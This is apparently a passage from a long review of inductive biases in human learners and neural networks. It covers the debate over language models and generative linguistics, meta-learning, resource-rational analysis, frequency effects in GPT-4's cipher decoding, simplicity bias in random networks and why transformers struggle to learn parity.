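Futrell and Mahowald's article appeared with commentaries, including from Bowers and Mitchell. In *LLMs are not children*, Lidz and Howitt objected that formal linguistic theory explains both the character of human languages and the course of children's learning better than language models do. *Not-So-Strange Love* (2026) instead argued that language models are compatible with generative theories such as Chomsky's. A network might succeed because it has learned the structures that linguists describe.

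Futrell and Mahowald agree in their reply that this is possible and worth testing. They also point out that Kallini and colleagues found every altered language harder to learn than its English control, whereas Bowers and Mitchell counted only two that were harder. Both descriptions are fair, since some of the differences were very small. Futrell and Mahowald's better argument is that a model can be informative about learning even if it can also learn languages that people cannot.

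They add that people may not pass the test either. In a 2003 experiment by Musso and colleagues, volunteers learned an "impossible" version of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language. Some of the evidence that people treat such languages differently comes from brain scans. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) explains that researchers looked at whether a brain area associated with grammar responded the same way to rules based on structure and rules based on fixed word positions. Better evidence will be hard to get because volunteers' own languages influence how they learn invented ones, and raising children on an impossible language would be deeply unethical, as Kallini and Potts note in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025).

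Futrell and Mahowald claim that the innate biases behind language learning can be softer and broader in origin than Universal Grammar. They don't deny that people have such biases, or that some could be specific to language. They also concede that models need orders of magnitude more language than a child hears. Adding grammatical structure to networks has reduced the amount somewhat, but a large gap remains. This weakens the case that models need more data because they lack a built-in grammar, but the reason they need more is still unknown.

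### How to train a bias into a network

A learner that starts with weak biases can acquire stronger ones through meta-learning, which means practicing on many small learning problems instead of one large one. Griffiths and colleagues illustrate this with visual categories. In each problem, the network sees a few labeled objects and has to decide which new objects belong to the same category. If shape always determines the answer, the network learns to rely on shape in new problems. The same architecture would acquire a color bias if color determined the answer instead.

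Meta-learning can store such a bias in two ways. The first is to find starting parameters from which the network learns quickly. Call the starting parameters θ. For practice problem *k*, the network takes a small step of gradient descent on the problem's training examples:

$$\theta_k = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L(\theta; D^{(k)}_{\text{train}})$$

Here *L* is the loss, ∇ gives the direction in which it rises fastest, and α sets the size of the step. The training program then measures the loss of the adjusted network on the problem's test examples and changes θ to make the total of these losses smaller:

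$$\min_\theta \sum_k L(\theta_k; D^{(k)}_{\text{test}})$$

The program evaluates the starting parameters θ by how well they serve as a starting point for learning, not by how well they solve any problem directly. This makes θ act like a Bayesian prior.

McCoy and Griffiths used this method in 2025 to give a neural network an explicit prior. The prior was a probability distribution over formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules, such as all strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. They drew many languages from this distribution and trained the network to learn each one from sample strings. Afterwards, it could learn new formal languages from a few examples, as a Bayesian model with the same prior can. Because it was still an ordinary neural network, they could also train it on English, which is too complex for most models that search through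 explicit rules.

The benefit for English was small, and Bowers and Mitchell object that the added prior does not much reduce the amount of data that language models need. The method shows that a network can hold a strong, rule-like bias in its parameters, but people chose the prior and generated the practice languages from it. A supporter of built-in structure could see the practice phase as a stand-in for evolution.

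The second way keeps the parameters fixed after practice and puts the new problem's training examples in the network's input, so the network learns in context. Lake and Baroni used it in 2023 to test compositional generalization, the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. Philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that neural networks could not explain this ability. Someone who understands "dogs chase cats" also understands "cats chase dogs", but a network might learn one without the other.

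Lake and Baroni gave 25 adults a miniature language of invented words that stood for rows of colored circles. One word might mean a red circle, while another meant "repeat three times". After studying some examples, the volunteers had to work out new combinations, and they got about four in five right. The researchers trained the network on a long series of such languages. The words' meanings changed from one language to the next, so the network had to infer them from examples each time. On the volunteers' language, it was about as accurate as they were.

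The network also made mistakes similar to people's, such as replacing each word with one circle even when a word called for repetition. Lake and Baroni had deliberately included such mistakes in the practice problems, so the resemblance is partly a result of their design. Still, as Griffiths and colleagues point out, networks like this one capture the variety of people's answers better than models that follow the rules exactly. They also note that ordinary training, without such practice, often fails on these tasks even when the training data are perfectly systematic.

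### Learning from patterns without words

Both of these experiments used practice problems designed to teach a particular skill. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) used cellular automata, which are much further from language. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at each step according to the same local rule. The best-known example is Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on their neighbors.

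Lee and colleagues used grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. A tiny network with random, fixed parameters set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its eight neighbors. Each sequence of grids used a different network. The researchers discarded sequences that a standard file-compression program could shrink to half their size or less, since these were too predictable. They then cut the grids into blocks of four cells, treated each of the 10,000 possible blocks as a token, and trained a transformer to predict the next token.

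After 164 million of these tokens, they trained the transformer on ordinary text, mathematics or computer code. Its final perplexity was 4–6% lower than that of a model that skipped the automata stage, and it reached that model's final perplexity 1.3 to 1.6 times faster, even counting the automata tokens. More surprisingly, the automata worked better than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of educational web text, with 5% lower perplexity and 1.4 times faster training.

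Lee and colleagues suggest that the automata make a model infer a hidden rule from the current sequence, because there are no familiar words or topics to use instead. Their follow-up tests support this. Resetting the attention layers, which determine how much each position in a transformer draws on earlier ones, removed most of the benefit. The automata stage had also produced many more components that search for earlier occurrences of the current pattern, which is useful for learning in context.

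So a bias that helps with language does not have to come from language or from a built-in grammar. But a speed-up of 1.6 times is tiny compared with the gap between models and children, and gains on reasoning tests were modest. On one set of school mathematics problems, the share that the model solved within 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. The automata that helped most with code also had simpler patterns than those that helped most with web text. Lee and colleagues tested models of up to three billion parameters on at most 98 billion tokens, so it is unknown whether the advantage lasts over the trillions used for leading models.

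### Pretrained and untrained networks

Griffiths and colleagues conclude that a pretrained network can have entirely different inductive biases from an untrained one with the same architecture. Next-token prediction on a large, varied body of text resembles meta-learning, because the text contains many small tasks that a model can infer from the preceding words. Much of the older evidence against neural networks came from networks trained from scratch on a single task. Those networks often relied on superficial cues and failed to recombine what they had learned, but large language models will not necessarily fail in the same ways. Even in GPT-2's output, about 67% of sentences had a grammatical structure found nowhere in its training text.

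Training can give a network biases that once seemed to require built-in rules, and a network with those biases can learn from a few examples. This gives considerable support to the case for learning structure from data.

The opposing view is still partly supported, because fast learning depends on strong biases and the networks acquired theirs from data produced by rule-based systems, such as human language, computer code, mathematics and invented formal languages. Networks trained on child-sized data sets do not yet have strong abilities of this kind. Children encounter words and numbers too, but they do not begin by reading large quantities of computer code, and Griffiths and colleagues leave open whether a network could develop the same biases from a child's actual experience.

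## The case that limits and goals shape the solution

One explanation for why people have the biases they do, whether inborn or learned, is that a mind's solutions follow from the problems it has had to solve and the limits under which it solved them. Biologists often explain animals' abilities this way. For example, Clark's nutcrackers, which bury thousands of seeds and dig them up months later, do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on stored food.

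This view implies that any learner that successfully solves human problems under human limits would arrive at something like human solutions, whatever it was made of.

### Three human limits

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that people have limited time, computation and communication, and that much of what we regard as intelligence is a way of coping with these limits.

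People learn quickly because their time is limited. Someone who needed thousands of examples to recognize a tiger would have died before seeing them all, and even a lifetime is less than a million hours. Engineers can usually give a machine more data. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 trained on over 400 billion tokens. If each token is counted as a word, a person speaking nonstop at 150 words per minute would need about 5,000 years to say that much. People cannot add data in this way, so they need strong inductive biases towards the right solutions.

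Limited computation explains why people break problems into parts. Every scrambled Rubik's Cube has a solution of 20 moves or fewer, but these shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn. The fastest human solvers take around 50 moves, using a method that fits in a booklet. They memorize a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work towards subgoals, such as completing one side. Similarly, Go experts sometimes find a computer's moves alien because they serve no recognizable subgoal. The program makes these moves because it calculates a small advantage many moves later.

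People cannot copy what they know directly into another brain, so they use language, teach with well-chosen examples, write things down and divide work among specialists. An engineer can copy all of a trained network's parameters to another machine, so networks have less need for these methods.

This argument explains why fast learning is useful, but not how people manage it. It also doesn't settle whether people's biases are built in or learned, since a strong bias helps a short-lived learner either way. Griffiths acknowledges that all animals have the same three limits, so the limits alone cannot explain why only people have schools and written language.

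### When thinking has a price

Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turned the idea of limited computation into a method for modeling the mind. A procedure is resource-rational if it has the highest expected benefit after subtracting the cost of computing. Slightly simplified, the best procedure *h*\* is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result of } h)] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost of running } h] \Big)$$

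*H* is the set of procedures the brain can carry out, *u* measures how good a result is, and 𝔼 is the average over possible outcomes. The cost covers the time and mental resources the person could have used for something else.

Suppose a diner has a menu of ten dishes. Each dish would give between 0 and 100 points of enjoyment, with every value equally likely, and the diner has to think about a dish to learn its value. The exact method is to think about all ten and order the best, which gives 91 points on average. A rougher method is to order the first dish worth at least 80 points, or the best of the ten if none is that good. With this method, the diner thinks about only 4.5 dishes on average and gets an average of 88 points. Ordering at random takes no thought and gives an average of 50 points.

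| Method | Net points if thinking is free | Net points at 2 points per dish | Net points at 15 points per dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consider all ten dishes | **91** | 71 | −59 |
| Take the first dish worth 80 or more | 88 | **79** | 21 |
| Order at random | 50 | 50 | **50** |

The exact method is best only when the penalty for thinking is small or zero. At a penalty of 2 points per dish, the rough method wins by 8 points, and at 15 points the diner should not think at all. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon called the rough method satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough.

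Lieder and Griffiths propose that evolution, childhood development and experience have already found good procedures for most of our decisions, so the diner does not have to spend effort working one out at the table. They also expect these procedures to be imperfect, because the processes that find them are limited too.

### What next-word prediction does to other tasks

Language models have different goals and limits from people, so this view predicts that they will make different mistakes. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) predicted that, because these models learn mainly by predicting the next word of internet text, they would do worse when the correct answer was improbable text, even on tasks where probability should not matter.

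Their main example was the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "owl" becomes "bjy" and "own" becomes "bja". By Bayes' rule, the probability of an answer given the coded text is

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{answer})\,P(\text{answer})$$

where ∝ means "is proportional to". A model that knew the cipher perfectly would give "own" no chance of producing "bjy", so it would not matter how common the word was. But suppose a model knows the cipher imperfectly and treats "bjy" as 50 times as likely to come from "owl" as from "own". If the sentence so far makes "own" 1,000 times as probable as "owl", then "own" ends up 20 times as probable overall. GPT-4 made exactly this mistake, decoding "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" as a sentence ending in "own". McCoy and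 colleagues do not claim that the model calculates these two quantities separately, only that its errors should look as if it did.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decode shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The encoded texts were news sentences, versions with unlikely words swapped in, and those altered versions with their words shuffled. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences correctly but only 13% of the shuffled ones.

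They also predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty. The table shows some of GPT-4's results.

| Task | More common version | Less common version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 1: 82% | Shift of 2: 2% |
| Form a word from a list of words | From their first letters: 76% | From their second letters: 3% |
| Multiply and add | × 9/5, + 32: 33% | × 7/5, + 31: 0% |
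| Sort words | Alphabetical order: 80% | Reverse alphabetical order: 32% |

Alphabetical order is about 150 times as common in internet text as reverse alphabetical order, but reverse order might also simply be harder. Sorting numbers helps separate the effects of frequency and difficulty, because web pages mention ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in both directions, at 82% and 80%.

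When GPT-4 was very bad at a cipher, its answers sometimes had nothing to do with the coded message. Asked to decode a sentence about a university professor with a shift of 10, it produced the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. This also fits the formula, since a model that gets almost no information from the code can rely only on the probability of the answer.

### Reasoning models and later tests

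GPT-4 answered these questions directly. In 2024, OpenAI released o1, which works through problems step by step before answering. It learned to do this through additional training by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful outputs. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1 in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the shift cipher, o1 decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. It was still less accurate on the least probable sentences, but it did nearly as well on them as GPT-4 had done on the most probable.

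For o1, the difference between common and rare tasks mostly disappeared. For instance, it formed words from first letters 100% of the time and from second letters 99.9% of the time, though it used far more tokens on the second task. Part of the difference returned on harder problems. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 again did better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. We should expect this if solutions reflect everything a system was trained to do, since o1 was trained to reason but probably also to predict text.

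Two 2025 papers found a similar weakness with famous puzzles. A river-crossing puzzle becomes trivial if the boat can carry everything at once. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* found that models, including reasoning models, solved well-known puzzles but tended to fail simplified versions like this one, often by reproducing parts of the original solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* reported the same pattern in 11 models, using 25 classic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Prompts that asked for structured reasoning helped but did not close the gap.

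By early 2026, the best models avoided many of these traps. *BrainBench* (2026) includes a group of questions that invite a common but wrong assumption. Average accuracy on these questions was 52%. GPT-4o Mini scored lowest, at 7%, while Claude Opus with extended reasoning scored 87%.

A network's size also affects which tasks it learns. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted tasks into pretraining data at controlled frequencies. Larger networks learned rare tasks that smaller ones did not. A small network learns the common tasks at the expense of the rare ones, so machines also have limits that shape their solutions.

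Language models still had difficulty copying text exactly in late 2026. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), the best of three commercial models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied passages from contracts without error 56% of the time. The improbability of the text may not be the main reason for such errors. *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) points out that training minimizes the average error per token, which does not guarantee that a long output will be perfect. If a model gets each token right 99.9% of the time and its errors are independent, it will copy a 1,000-token passage perfectly only 37% of the time.

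Changing the training goal greatly improved copying. One model with eight billion parameters copied 19% of the contract passages correctly. A procedure for copying whole stretches of text raised this to 23%, and combining it with further training raised it to 99%. The network could evidently learn to copy, but its original training had not encouraged reliable copying enough.

The objective is only part of the explanation. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave small models from Google and Meta strings of random letters and asked which shift had produced them. The strings contained no evidence for one shift over another, but every model favored some shifts, and which ones it favored varied by model. All of these models learned to predict text, so their preferences must also depend on something else, such as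 their training data or design.

### Language models with a second task

Psychologists study the limits of human thinking by giving people two tasks at once. The second task makes people more likely to misread an implausible sentence as a plausible one. For example, they may take "The bartender was blended by the cocktail" to mean that the bartender blended the cocktail. They rely more on what usually happens and less on the grammar.

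Emura and Sugawara (2026) tried this on seven language models in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*. They mixed the words of a sentence with the numbers and signs of addition problems, then asked a yes/no question about who did what. In one condition, the model had to solve the problems before answering. In another, they showed it the same mixture but told it to ignore the arithmetic, to separate the effect of the second task from that of a jumbled sentence. They also tested each model on plain sentences.

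GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini tended to lose more accuracy on implausible sentences when they had to do the arithmetic. The effect was small in o3-mini and o4-mini, which stayed close to 100% accuracy. The other four models did worse on implausible sentences when arithmetic was mixed in, whether or not they had to solve it.

GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini made many of their mistakes on sentences that become plausible without the small grammatical words. For example, "The chef sent the friend to the gift" reduces to "chef send friend gift".

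Emura and Sugawara also tested people, though only 14 of the 33 they recruited met the inclusion criteria. Accuracy on plausible sentences fell from 95% without arithmetic to 82% with it, and on implausible ones from 92% to 75%. The sample was too small for a statistical test, but the pattern agrees with earlier experiments.

Emura and Sugawara conclude that limited resources make some models read more like people. They may be right, but it is less clear what resource the arithmetic uses up in a language model. The models also write out their answers to the problems first, which puts more text between the sentence and the question. The researchers could not explain why GPT-4o showed the effect and GPT-4.1 did not, and they caution that other prompts might give different results.

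Bayes' rule offers a simpler link between people and models. Anything that makes the grammar harder to use, whether cluttered input or a memory weakened by fatigue, makes a learner rely more on prior expectations. Two learners with quite different limits could therefore make the same mistake. GPT-4 wrote "own" instead of "owl" for the same reason.

People and models may also find the same problems hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared how long people took to choose the best explanation with how many tokens models used on the same questions. Models tended to use more tokens on the questions that took people longer, even after the researchers adjusted for question length.

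### Whether any behavior could count as optimal

Critics can object that almost any behavior is optimal under some limit. If a diner orders at random, we can assume that thinking about each dish subtracts 15 points, and if the diner considers all ten dishes, we can assume that it subtracts none. Because we can fit either diner by choosing the limit after seeing the behavior, the fit doesn't explain why either one behaved that way.

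Researchers can address this by setting the penalty for thinking before they make predictions. In the menu example, the best threshold is 80 points when considering each dish subtracts 2 points, but 60 when it subtracts 8. A researcher could estimate the penalty from one set of choices, then increase it, perhaps with a time limit, and check whether the diner becomes less picky by the predicted amount. Lieder and Griffiths include such a test in their method. They also allow researchers to revise their assumptions when a prediction fails, so a revised model needs testing on new behavior before its success provides much evidence for it.

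Some predictions fail. In a standard experiment, people watch moving dots and judge whether more are going left or right, earning points for correct answers. They gather more evidence before answering than the amount researchers have calculated would earn points fastest. Lieder and Griffiths say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and present their approach as a method, not a complete theory of the mind.

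This objection applies less to *Embers of Autoregression*, because its predictions came from the models' training goal and from counts of how often tasks appear in text. McCoy and colleagues even predicted which wrong words GPT-4 would produce. One result fits less well, because GPT-4 was better at shifts of 1 and 3 than at a shift of 13, which is by far the most common in the web text they examined. They suggest that GPT-4's training data contained a different mix of documents, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

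Other critics accept the general approach but want to change or limit it. Haas and Klein (2020) argue in *Holistic resource-rational analysis* that the method misses how mental processes compete for shared resources, so the best procedure for one task may depend on everything else the mind is doing. Colombo (2020) argues in *Resource-rationality as a normative standard of human rationality* that the approach is convincing as a method for studying the mind but not as a standard for how people ought to think.

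Even when the effort of thinking is measured correctly, several procedures can be equally good. A diner who reads the menu from the bottom does just as well, on average, as one who starts at the top, so the effort of thinking cannot explain which way a diner reads.

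## How a network's design and training procedure choose among solutions

Several solutions can fit the training data equally well, but training still ends at one setting of the parameters. A model with only two weights can show how this happens.

The model multiplies its first input by w₁ and its second by w₂, then adds the results. It has a single training example, in which the inputs are 1 and 2 and the correct output is 5, so the weights must satisfy

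$$w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$$

Infinitely many pairs of weights do this. Gradient descent starting from (0, 0) arrives at (1, 2). A learner designed to use as few non-zero weights as possible could arrive at (0, 2.5) or (5, 0). The usual version of this method also keeps the total size of the weights small, so it arrives at (0, 2.5). Given the new input (1, 0), the weights (1, 2) predict 1 and the weights (0, 2.5) predict 0.

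Gradient descent reaches (1, 2) because every step moves w₂ twice as far as w₁. The second input is twice as large as the first, so a change in w₂ affects the output twice as much as the same change in w₁. If the loss is the squared error and the step size is 0.05, the weights go from (0, 0) to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and the error halves each time. Since w₂ is always twice w₁, the only solution the weights can reach is (1, 2).

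This is also the solution with the smallest norm, which is the weights' distance from zero, √(w₁² + w₂²). To move from (1, 2) to another solution without changing the output, we have to raise w₁ by some amount 2t and lower w₂ by t. The squared norm is then

$$(1+2t)^2 + (2-t)^2 = 5 + 5t^2$$

which is smallest when t is zero. Nothing in the loss asks for small weights. The preference comes from the starting point and the direction of the steps. If training starts from (3, 0) instead, it ends at (3.4, 0.8), the solution nearest to that start, and predicts 3.4 for the new input.

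*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) describes the same bias toward small norms in linear models with many more weights than examples. The proof does not carry over directly to deep networks, which multiply the weights of successive layers together. Much of what we know about their inductive biases therefore comes from experiments.

### Random networks mostly compute simple functions

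One such experiment is to set a network's parameters at random, before any training, and see which function it computes, where a function is a rule that gives an output for every possible input. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) reports this experiment on a small network that takes seven yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no answer. Seven such inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions, and the network can express almost all of them.

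Among ten billion random networks, some functions came up repeatedly. If every function were equally likely, the networks would almost certainly all have computed different ones. The formula that Valle Pérez and colleagues fitted to the results implies that the most common function appears about once in every 89 networks, and that the rarest is about 10³⁹ times less likely.

The common functions were all simple. This agrees with a bound from information theory:

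$$P(f) \le 2^{-a\tilde{K}(f)+b}$$

P(f) is the probability that random parameters produce the function *f*, which makes it the network's prior. K̃(f) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, which nobody can compute exactly. The estimate is based on how much the function's 128 answers, written as a string of 0s and 1s, can be compressed by using the string's repetitions. The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on the function. If *a* is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves a function's highest possible probability. If *b* is also 0, a function of complexity 10 could appear at most once in 1,024 networks, and one of complexity 60 at most once in about 10¹⁸.

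The bound predicts what form the bias will take if networks are biased, but it does not prove that they are, so the case for a simplicity bias depends on the sampling experiments.

The strength of the bias also matters, because complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function at any given level of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found roughly this balance in a ten-layer network, then removed it by spreading the random starting weights eight times as widely. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but complex functions were so numerous that most random networks computed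 one of them.

They then trained both versions on 64 of the 128 cases and tested them on the other 64. The version with the weaker bias made far more mistakes when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any set of 64 training cases, and a learner that chose among them at random did no better than guessing.

This is stronger evidence than random sampling alone, because the researchers changed the bias while keeping the architecture and training algorithm the same. But spreading the starting weights more widely might also affect training in other ways. Networks trained on handwritten digits and small photographs also generalized worse when their starting weights were more widely spread, but these networks were too large for the researchers to repeat the full analysis.

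Gradient descent may contribute less to the choice of solution than the two-weight example suggests. Mingard and colleagues combined the prior with the data using Bayes' rule, without modeling gradient descent, and predicted fairly accurately how complex the trained networks' functions would be. Wilson cites an experiment in which researchers drew random parameters until a network fit the data. Networks found this way could generalize about as well as trained ones.

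The two-weight model gives similar results. If we draw both weights from a bell curve centered on zero and keep only the pairs that fit the example, the remaining pairs scatter around (1, 2), and their average prediction for the new input is 1. Gradient descent goes straight to (1, 2), the center of these pairs. Still, Mingard and colleagues expect the training algorithm to add useful biases, especially in large models such as GPT-4, and their account doesn't explain them.

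### Smooth patterns come first

Training also affects the order in which a network learns things. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, cite earlier findings that several kinds of network favor low frequencies, or patterns that vary slowly as the input changes. A network learning to predict a town's temperature from the date would usually learn the seasonal changes before the week-to-week ones.

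Suppose each training step removes half of the remaining error in the seasonal pattern but only 1% of the remaining error in the weekly one. After ten steps, about 0.1% of the seasonal error and 90% of the weekly error remain. If training stops there, the network predicts a smooth curve, even though it could have fit every cold week in the data. Stopping early helps if the weekly variation is noise but hurts if the network should learn it.

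### How much of this older theory explains

Wilson argues that existing theory can explain why large networks generalize. Many researchers thought a new theory was needed after Zhang and colleagues found in 2016 that convolutional networks could perfectly learn random labels for photographs. Similar networks did well on new photographs when trained with correct labels. Theories based on how many rules a learner can fit could not explain why such flexible networks generalized.

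A much simpler model does the same thing. Wilson fitted curves using powers of *x* up to x¹⁵⁰, with a penalty that grew with the power, so the curves bent only as much as the data required. The penalty favors a straight line when the points lie close to one, but the curve still bends enough to pass through every point when the points are pure noise.

The theorem about short descriptions that Goldblum and colleagues used covers this case. For error rates, it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

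$$\text{error on new cases} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of training examples and P(h) is the probability of the learned rule under a prior chosen in advance. Suppose a network learns 10,000 examples perfectly, and its rule compresses to 1,000 bits. With a prior that halves for every bit, P(h) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, and we can be 95% confident that the error on new cases is at most 19%. If the rule takes 100,000 bits, the limit comes out above 100% and guarantees nothing.

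The formula does not include the number of parameters. Wilson reports that a calculation of this kind for a network with millions of parameters guaranteed an error of at most 16.6% on a standard set of small photographs.

This theory explains why a compressible solution should generalize, but not why training finds one. Wilson suggests that, as networks grow, the parameter settings that give simple solutions make up a larger share of all the settings that fit the data, which makes simple solutions easier to find. But Wilson also calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger bias toward compressible solutions, so the experiments with random networks are still needed.

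### What convolutional networks build in

Architecture can narrow the choice before training starts. Suppose the two-weight model has to use the same weight for both inputs. The requirement becomes 3w = 5, so the only solution is w = 5/3, and the model predicts about 1.67 for the new input.

Convolutional networks share weights across an image. In a plain layer that turns a gray image of 32 by 32 pixels into another grid of the same size, each of the 1,024 outputs has a separate weight for each of the 1,024 pixels, for a total of more than a million weights. A convolutional layer can compute every output from a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, using the same nine weights each time. The small patches also build in the assumption that neighboring pixels belong together.

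Weight sharing is a restriction bias, which Wilson would rather turn into a preference. The designer can penalize differences between weights instead of forcing them to be equal. Wilson cites experiments in which networks with these soft biases often did as well as restricted ones when the data had an exact symmetry, and much better when the symmetry was only approximate. Networks can also learn such regularities from data. After training, image transformers can respond even more consistently than convolutional networks when an object moves, because convolutional networks lose some consistency when they process images at a coarser resolution.

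Well-chosen starting weights can make up for much of the difference between architectures. Bencomo and colleagues tested this by using meta-learning to find starting weights for 430 networks of four designs. In one task, a network was given images of five objects and had to work out which ones a rule such as "red and square" covered. Starting from random weights, a plain layered network reached 64% accuracy after 200 steps and a convolutional network reached 72%. With meta-learned starting weights, they reached 82% and 84% after one step. However, all four designs failed badly on problems very different from those used in meta-learning.

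### Why parity is hard for transformers

Transformers tend to learn functions whose output rarely changes when one part of the input changes. Researchers measure this by average sensitivity. For a string of ones and zeros, they flip each digit in turn and count the flips that change the output, then average the count over all strings of the same length.

| Function | Sensitivity with 3 digits | With 15 digits | With 101 digits |
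|---|---|---|---|
| What is the first digit? | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Are most of the digits ones? (majority) | 1.5 | 3.1 | 8.0 |
| Is the number of ones odd? (parity) | 3 | 15 | 101 |

Parity has the highest sensitivity possible, since flipping any input bit changes the answer. Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, found that transformers with random parameters lean more towards low-sensitivity functions than do recurrent networks, an older design that carries forward a running summary of its input. During training, both kinds of network learned low-sensitivity functions first, but the transformers ended up with less sensitive ones.

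Transformers can compute parity in principle, but they have trouble learning to. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) proves that one layer is not enough to compute it and constructs a four-layer transformer that does.

Hahn and Rofin explain why transformers have trouble learning parity, which is whether the number of ones in an input is odd or even. A transformer's attention mechanism takes weighted averages of its inputs. If it weights 100 binary digits equally, the average is 0.50 for fifty ones, 0.51 for fifty-one and 0.52 for fifty-two, and the parity answer has to switch each time. The network can compute majority, which is whether more than half the digits are ones, by checking which side of 0.5 the average falls on, but for parity it has to magnify very small differences that shrink as the input gets longer. This also magnifies the effect of any small error in the parameters.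 Hahn and Rofin proved that, for long enough inputs, even a tiny random change to the parameters will usually spoil a transformer's parity answers. Because these solutions are isolated, a training procedure that searches in small steps is unlikely to find one.

The theory predicts that a transformer trained to compute parity on short strings will fail on longer ones, because parameters that are nearly right may work for 20 digits but not for 200. Earlier experiments had found this failure. The theory also predicts that writing out intermediate steps will help, because if the network writes down the parity so far after each digit, each step depends only on the previous result and the next digit.

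Hahn and Rofin tested these ideas by slightly changing the parameters of trained transformers and measuring how much the outputs changed. For parity, the change in output grew steadily as the strings lengthened from 4 to 30 digits. When the transformers wrote out intermediate steps, it stayed small even at about 300 digits. Hahn and Rofin also trained transformers on some of the outputs of a random function of ten-digit strings, and the transformers learned a function less sensitive than the correct one.

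Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, proved that a transformer with random starting parameters almost surely does not compute parity when inputs are long enough. In their experiments, transformers reliably learned majority. But the same proof applies to the first-digit function, which transformers learn well at the lengths researchers have tested, so results about extremely long inputs are only a rough guide to ordinary ones.

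Other designs avoid this difficulty. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that passes information along the string and takes more steps when the string is longer. The network learned parity from 16-digit strings and made no errors on strings of up to a million digits.

Large language models can make mistakes on parity when they answer immediately. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) told OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to give only the answer. It gave the correct parity for every string of up to four digits but the wrong parity for 11000. The low-sensitivity bias may not be the cause, because the form of the input also matters. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), one leading model could count 89 items separated by commas but only 19 separated by section signs. Claude Fable 5 counted lists of up to 317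 items almost without error, then failed abruptly on longer ones. An exact count also gives the parity, so a bias in the architecture does not determine what a large trained model can do.

### When a preference for insensitive functions helps

This preference helps when some of the training labels are wrong. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on such data, using functions that depend on only a few digits. The transformers learned the functions almost perfectly, while the recurrent networks fitted the errors and generalized poorly.

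Errors in the inputs are harder to deal with. Suppose the correct answer is yes only when three particular digits are all ones, and each digit in the training data has a 25% chance of being flipped. When all three appear as ones, the probability that they were all originally ones is 0.75³, or 42%, so the best guess is no even then. A learner that does as well as possible on the noisy data will output no for every input, and will be wrong on one in eight clean inputs.

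Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) showed in *Trapped by simplicity* that transformers have this problem with many functions. The transformers handled flipped digits well when the function was a parity or majority of a few digits, because for many such functions the correct rule is also the best one for noisy data. On randomly chosen functions of a few digits, they did almost as well as possible on noisy data but typically failed on clean data. Recurrent networks also failed, although they lacked the strong preference for simple functions, so removing that preference would not be enough to solve the problem.

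### Can one transformer suit every task?

Transformers now handle text, images and speech with only small changes to their design, which might suggest that their biases suit almost anything. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this by letting the data alter part of the architecture.

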